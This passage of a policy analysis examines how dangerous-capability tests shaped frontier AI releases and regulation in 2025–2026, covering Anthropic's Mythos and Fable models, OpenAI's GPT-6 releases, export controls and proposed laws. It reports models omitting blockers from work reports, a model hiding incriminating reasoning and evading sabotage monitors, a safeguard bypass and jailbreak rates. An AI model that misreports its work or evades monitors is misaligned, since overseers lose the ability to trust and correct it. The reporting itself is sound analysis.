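That was sensible with such small groups. Anthropic reported a spread of about 13 points around each average. If that is a standard deviation, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.7. The upper limit of five times was less sensible, because no model could have reached it in this trial. The group without Claude averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much. Anthropic also had an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8.

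Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and whether tests like these measure the danger at all. Anthropic itself was unsure how a gain in the trial would translate to the real world. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, was more definite in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying that Opus 4 had performed significantly better than both Google search and earlier models.

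Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company began building the safeguards because it expected a later model to need them, having decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. The results therefore did not prompt the work. When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it had still not determined that the model required ASL-3 protections, and it said it might relax them if further tests were reassuring.

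But the results probably did determine which model got the protections. Anthropic had them ready and could have applied them to Sonnet 4 too, but concluded that the weaker model did not need them. We can therefore compare two models with different scores from the same developer, with the same safeguards available, which we could not do for most of the face recognition companies. The comparison is imperfect because both of Sonnet 4's virology scores were in the middle range where Anthropic's rule called for more evaluation.

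Anthropic gave up fairly little. The classifiers needed moderately more computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, but customers could still buy the model.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run commands on a computer and write reports. The company treated the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards for that level, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025). The web version of the card states that OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

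ChatGPT Agent was the first release that OpenAI defended by pointing to its safeguards, rather than by arguing that the model lacked dangerous abilities. Test scores alone do not explain the change. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, noted that the agent performed much like earlier OpenAI models such as o3 in dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI mentioned new risks from the agent's access to a command line and its wider reach. It may also have become more cautious, or simply have finished building the safeguards.

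A year later, the High rating no longer distinguished OpenAI's new models from one another. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in that family as High in both biology and cybersecurity, including the fastest and cheapest. The evaluations could still affect the safeguards, which OpenAI said it had adapted to what each model could do.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

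On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The evidence about its hacking skills was much stronger than the evidence about Opus 4 and biology, because the testers could test the dangerous activity directly. They asked the model to find unknown flaws in real software, and it found thousands.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to attack a system) only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. It also found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The batch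 of about a thousand runs that found this flaw cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

Outsiders could not check most of this at the time, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. The researchers instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, so that they could later prove what they had known. They also hired security contractors, whose severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed.

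According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could use the model to find and fix flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also gave up the revenue from selling its best model to everyone else. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, since it sets the price of its own service.

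Anthropic said it limited the release because the same skills would help attackers if anyone could buy them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, later called the model's ability to build exploits one of the company's main motivations for the decision. ABI Research, in *Anthropic Announces Limited Access Alliance, Project Glasswing*, suggested a shortage of computing power as another possible reason.

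A capacity shortage may have made the decision easier, but it does not explain the decision well. Anthropic was still short of capacity in June, when it released a similar model to the public and rationed access. It could have done the same in April. It also chose partners whose software many other people depend on, which fits the security explanation better. The test results therefore very likely changed this release.

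The evaluations changed the release, but Anthropic stated in the system card that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", the company's safety framework. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low. In a discussion under *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one reader disputed the view that the policy had failed to control the release, suggesting that Anthropic had identified a more specific threat. Both views are partly right, because Anthropic acted on the danger it had found, but no published threshold required it to, so it could also have released the model without breaking the policy.

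The system card records one other delay. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time Anthropic spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before allowing staff to use it widely. The check went well, and internal use began on 24 February.

### What widened access

Anthropic said in April that it wanted to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Access then grew quickly:

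- 2 June: Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care.
- 9 June: it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The same underlying model, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the existing partners as Claude Mythos 5.
- 6 October: it opened a larger programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". A week later, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it called its safeguards robust enough. It had been improving them for months, so they may have been nearly finished by 2 June. But Anthropic had never published a standard that they had to meet, and nobody outside the company could tell whether the safeguards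 had improved enough or Anthropic had accepted more risk.

In published tests, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours in a programme that paid them to look for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get round a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks. They found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic said that preventing such jailbreaks entirely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and laborious enough to catch.

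These safeguards flagged legitimate requests. When the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. If the rate were 4% and one session in 1,000 were a real attempt at misuse, 39 of every 40 interventions would be false alarms, even if the classifiers caught every attempt. Biologists were affected more than most users because the older model handled most of their requests. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help it detect attacks.

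The new model cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, though Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that it cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models.

### Nineteen days offline

Three days after the launch, the US government banned all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked at Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

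According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

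Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. In later tests, it found that eight other models, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration code, which partly supported its argument. If those results are right, the bypass revealed a gap in Fable 5's safeguards but little danger that other models did not already pose.

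The timing and Anthropic's explanation indicate that the report led to the withdrawal, though Anthropic's account is one-sided and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

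Before launch, Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and Anthropic took the results as support for a release. The model then went offline over a single narrow bypass because a government with the power to act thought it serious. Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first two measures.

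### OpenAI's releases at its highest level

The pause in August delayed some work inside OpenAI, but the company later released Astra as GPT-6 Astra even though it had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released two more models at that level, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

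OpenAI said in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that it had added monitoring for misaligned behaviour, "with significant compute cost", whenever outside customers' use of the model involved tools. Misaligned behaviour is conduct that the people in charge did not intend, such as sabotage. The company wanted to see how the model behaved in practice and to have a second line of defence in case its training had failed. It may have planned the monitoring regardless of the cybersecurity result, since it already used a similar system internally and its explanation was not based on that result.

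A smaller repair followed the tests of the GPT-6.2 models. In two of these tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to write reports that left out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user may then think that a job is finished when part of it was never done. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

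OpenAI launched the models without eliminating the fault. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced the omissions. This kind of fix is quick and takes little work, but it works only where someone has applied it, so it is more like changing a face-match threshold than retraining an algorithm. Developers who build their own products on the same models may need to write similar instructions themselves. The link between finding and repair is unusually clear because the instructions address the exact fault that the tests exposed, but the decision was also easy because it did not delay the release.

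### Releases on disputed evidence

Companies have released some models when important tests were missing or outside experts disagreed with the company's conclusions. ASL-3 covers chemical and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones, but Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own on Claude Opus 4. It said it prioritized biology and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested the model for nuclear risks, but to protect secrets it gave Anthropic only general results, which Anthropic did not publish.

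An outside tester also advised against deploying an early version of Opus 4, according to a comment under *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical essay from 2025. Anthropic kept training the model afterwards, so the advice does not show that the company released a version its tester considered unsafe.

OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, Sol. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's system card, questions whether such results are good news, noting that the model could avoid incriminating itself in its written reasoning and evade OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Fewer flags could therefore mean that the model misbehaves less or that it hides misbehaviour better. The same doubt applies to the monitoring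 that OpenAI added for customers, because it parallels the internal system.

Anthropic admitted that late in the process it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating Mythos Preview's capabilities. The model also did so well on many objectively scored tests that the company had to rely more on trends and on staff impressions, which it called "inherently subjective". It still judged the evidence good enough for a limited release.

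### The promise that Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, two months before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic replaced its safety policy and removed its unilateral commitment to pause. It argued that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. The new policy also added a requirement for regular risk reports.

Before Anthropic adopted the new policy, it had been finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed AI R&D-4, the old threshold for automating entry-level research. The new policy has no such threshold. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic described the nearest equivalent as a threshold for models that staff rely on heavily and that have enough access and independence to carry out sabotage. It believes several of its past models would meet that description. A separate threshold for automated research applies only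 if AI compresses two years of progress into one, which is much harder than doing a junior researcher's job.

Anthropic rewrote the rule just as results were approaching the threshold. The change may have been an honest correction, since a threshold that nobody can test reliably is not much use, and the company now has to examine the risk of sabotage even for models that would have fallen below the old threshold. But whatever the motive, Anthropic no longer had to rule out the capability it was finding hardest to rule out, and it no longer had to pause automatically if it failed to secure a dangerous model.

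Critics focused on the pause. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warned about. The organisers cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

Mythos Preview is some evidence in Anthropic's favour, because the company voluntarily restricted the model only weeks after dropping the promise. But the decision was relatively easy, because Anthropic expected many rivals to need another six to twelve months to build comparable models, so it would not immediately lose customers to them. The old promise would have mattered most in a close race, when a company has the strongest reason to continue.

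### The automated-research threshold

METR questioned Anthropic's evidence about automated research well before the company said it had reached its threshold. Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, concluded that the risk from automated research was low. In May, METR (2026) found that this part of the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its own staff about how they used the models, but METR thought the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The argument also overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

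METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had summarised but not published, including internal tests and the survey. Readers therefore could not verify the report's conclusions for themselves. The review came about three months after the release of Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the report, so it could not have influenced the decision to release that model.

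In April, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview improved on its predecessors by more than expected from the earlier trend. It attributed the gain to causes other than AI's help with research and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but it held that conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, was less reassuring. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the speed-up.

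Five days later Anthropic disclosed, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It probably learned little from METR's assessment, which used Anthropic's own internal data. Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR had estimated acceleration that had already happened, and only on well-specified tasks, which are easier for AI than open-ended research. At most, the assessment may have made it harder for Anthropic to keep saying that it was below the threshold.

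The policy now requires Anthropic to carry out its longer list of security and monitoring projects. Anthropic will probably also need outside reviews of its risk reports, given how much of METR's evidence it redacted. But the policy does not automatically require Anthropic to delay or withdraw a model, and its conditional promises to delay would not apply in a close race with a careless competitor.

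## What could oblige a developer to act on a dangerous-capability result?

A government could make a developer delay a dangerous model even when the company's own policy does not, but only if it has the right powers. Four powers are easy to confuse, and different bodies held them in December 2026:

- Seeing a result: the European Commission can demand a developer's test documents. British and American testing institutes mostly depend on developers' cooperation.
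- Requiring a test: European Union law makes developers evaluate their most capable models. No US federal law does.
- Requiring publication: California makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and a summary of their risk assessments. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027.
- Stopping a release: the European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the European market. The US government forced a withdrawal in June 2026, but it used export controls because it had no law on unsafe models.

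### Testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, test models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. These agreements can give testers good access. After its models went offline in June, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests.

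Voluntary access can also end. The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute before release. It had reversed that request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British institute had no legal right to the models, so it could not have required developers to share them.

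The American centre's independence is also in doubt. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This may bring worrying results to powerful people sooner, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust the centre when it reports that a model is safe.

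President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order does not set up a similar test for biological weapons, and it rules out using this system to create a compulsory licence.

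The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing those models with other governments. The administration could disclose who must respond to a bad result, and how, while still keeping the test questions secret to make it harder for developers to train on them.

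In December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House's AI task force to hire an external safety auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

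### What existing laws require

The main laws apply to models that took a great deal of computing power to train, measured in arithmetic operations.

| Law | What triggers it | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Training with more than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
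| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10^26 operations; most duties also need annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

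The EU's AI Act goes furthest in obliging developers to act on such a result. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce it by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and fining developers. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also tell developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine developers that refuse. But the Act doesn't require approval before release, so a developer can release a model before the Commission has tested it.

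Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to define in advance which risks they will accept, and to go ahead only if a model's risks are acceptable. The developer makes that judgement first, but the Commission can challenge it.

Under California's law, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons. If a framework says only that the company will "consider" pausing, the state cannot use it to require a pause.

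A high score on a bioweapons test is not in itself a reportable incident under the state frontier AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says these laws generally tie a critical safety incident to actual harm, such as a death, though they also include cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, and describes all three state laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

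California nearly went further in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and required safeguards that outside auditors would check. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, although he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe the EU a fine of up to $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for one violation is about $1 million. California's fine is unlikely to outweigh the profit from an early launch, though a lawsuit by the state's attorney general might still embarrass the company.

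### How Washington stopped a release

The export controls of June 2026 were much more effective than any of these fines, since they took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone, but they were also much harder to predict. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible bypass. Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the Commerce Department which legal powers, technical evaluations and standards of evidence it had used (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

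The German broadcaster DW reported that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to conditions, including that it look for and address security problems itself. There was no published standard that Anthropic could meet to get its models back.

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI had shown officials the models' capabilities beforehand. In July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need the president's permission in practice, regardless of the executive order's wording.

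The think tank is a critic of the president, but the OpenAI case supports its argument. OpenAI had just seen what the government did to a competitor, and it changed its plans without a legal order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". But two releases in one month are weak evidence of a permanent system, and outsiders don't know whether OpenAI could have refused.

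### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations.

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
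| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What the government could do | Block a dangerous model, but with no binding federal safety standards | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release | Set safety standards and block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

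All three would let an evaluation stop a release, but they differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear or late. If developers finish ten models in a year and testers can examine only six in time, the other four would have to wait under the MONITOR Act, whereas a law that only lets officials block dangerous models could allow those four to go on sale untested unless officials stopped them without evidence.

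Staffing would matter under any of these laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a similar proposal and concluded that a mandatory check before release would be only as strong as the government's capacity to carry it out. It also suggested that, because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors.

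The FRONTIER Act has changed since July, when Trahan introduced it with a Republican, Jay Obernolte. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, the July version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally backed the revised bill, so the SAFE AI Act is the only proposal with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

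The SAFE AI Act is also the only one that directly addresses AI that speeds up AI research. Its sponsors first described it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Under the act, evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and the regulator could limit how fast a developer's models improve or require human oversight of its research. A finding like METR's about the pace of research at Anthropic could therefore lead to a legal limit. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

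Most of this would not start for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold over those 18 months. Regulators would then have to write standards for models far more capable than lawmakers had in mind.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

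### Should a government be able to block a model?

If the government had the legal power to block releases, it could make every company in a market wait, so a cautious developer would not lose customers by delaying alone. Anthropic says it wants the government to have this power, through a fair and transparent process set by statute. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that a draft bill the company had circulated to lawmakers would arguably make dangerous releases harder to stop.

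A statute could also restrain the government. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could now hold back one company's model and approve a rival's in secret, perhaps because his family had invested in the rival. It wants any restriction to be temporary, disclosed and subject to court review, and possibly to a vote in Congress to overturn it. In an August letter, senators made the related argument that clear rules would strengthen national security by preserving the incentive to build and use trusted American models (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026).

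The administration disagrees. In its executive order, it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The worry is that requiring approval would slow American companies while foreign competitors went ahead. Others object to having many different rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a federal law would help only if it replaced state laws. An earlier Senate draft would have replaced state laws while also letting the government block models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

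Delay has real drawbacks, but the administration's own actions weaken its case against a statute. It has already made one company withdraw two models and asked another to limit a launch, so companies risk having a release blocked without knowing how to avoid it. A published procedure might well burden them less.

A harder objection to answer is that the tests are too weak to settle whether a model is dangerous. When the evidence is unclear, an official who must approve every model may refuse too many, because people will blame the official for an attack but seldom for a useful product that arrived late. A short hold, with a deadline for the government to justify extending it, would reduce the harm from mistakes and give evaluators time to check whether an alarming first result was correct.

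### Did the DeepSeek test lead to bans?

Governments can also influence developers by refusing to buy from them, as Virginia did when it set a minimum score for face recognition. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek that could have supported a similar rule. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. The main results were:

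- Ability: the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best.
- Cost: one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.
- Hijacking: agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.
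- Jailbreaks: with a common technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- Propaganda: DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

CAISI had a political reason to find fault with Chinese models. The president's AI plan had ordered it to evaluate them, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The choice of benchmarks may have affected the size of the gaps, but a difference between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss. Without the underlying rates, the hijacking figure is less useful to a company choosing a model, because a 12-fold ratio could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%.

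The first bans on DeepSeek came before the Commerce Department's evaluation. Texas barred it from state government devices in January 2025, and Australia barred it from federal government systems in February. Reuters reported in March that Commerce Department bureaus had banned it from their own devices. These governments were mainly worried about security and sending data to China. Most of these were bans on use rather than purchasing rules, but they had a similar purpose.

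The annual defence act of December 2025, which came after the test, required the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI out of its systems. The test could have influenced this, but the act identifies the banned products by who developed them, so DeepSeek could not escape the ban by fixing its models' weakness to hijacking. A better test result would probably not have changed the decision.

Private companies seem to have paid less attention. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Companies chose these models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs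 called their adoption a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

The government's critical 2025 evaluation did not stop American companies from adopting Chinese models more than a year later. The companies may still have considered it. It covered only three models from one developer, newer Chinese models may be safer or better value, and a company can add its own protections. Federal purchasing rules apply only to agencies and contractors, so other companies can make their own choice.

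### What nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine its answers. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch the model off, add a classifier or watch for misuse. Anthropic did all three with Fable 5. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers without telling the developer, and can retrain it to remove its refusals.

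Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests after the June withdrawal. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, usually publishes its models' weights. The US government could make Anthropic take its model offline within hours, but no government can do that to copies of a published model on private computers around the world.

A later finding can still help people who want to use a published model safely. If tests show that criminals can easily hijack it, a company can add protections, switch to another model or wait for a better version. A purchasing ban also works because the buyer is the one who might be harmed. But someone who wants to make a weapon has no reason to give up a model that tests show could help. If 990 of 1,000 users deleted their copies after a warning, the ten who kept them might include everyone who meant to misuse the model.

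Recalling a model achieves much less once its weights are public. The European Commission could tell the developer to stop distributing it, and hosting services could remove it, but existing copies would still work. For the most dangerous capabilities, the evaluation has to come before the developer publishes the weights, and someone has to be able to stop publication if the result is bad. The American bills could give a regulator that power over developers within US jurisdiction, but a Chinese company could publish its weights abroad without the regulator's permission. Even when the danger is only to users, a late finding can be hard to act on. The House chairs warned that removing Chinese models from American companies' systems would take years.
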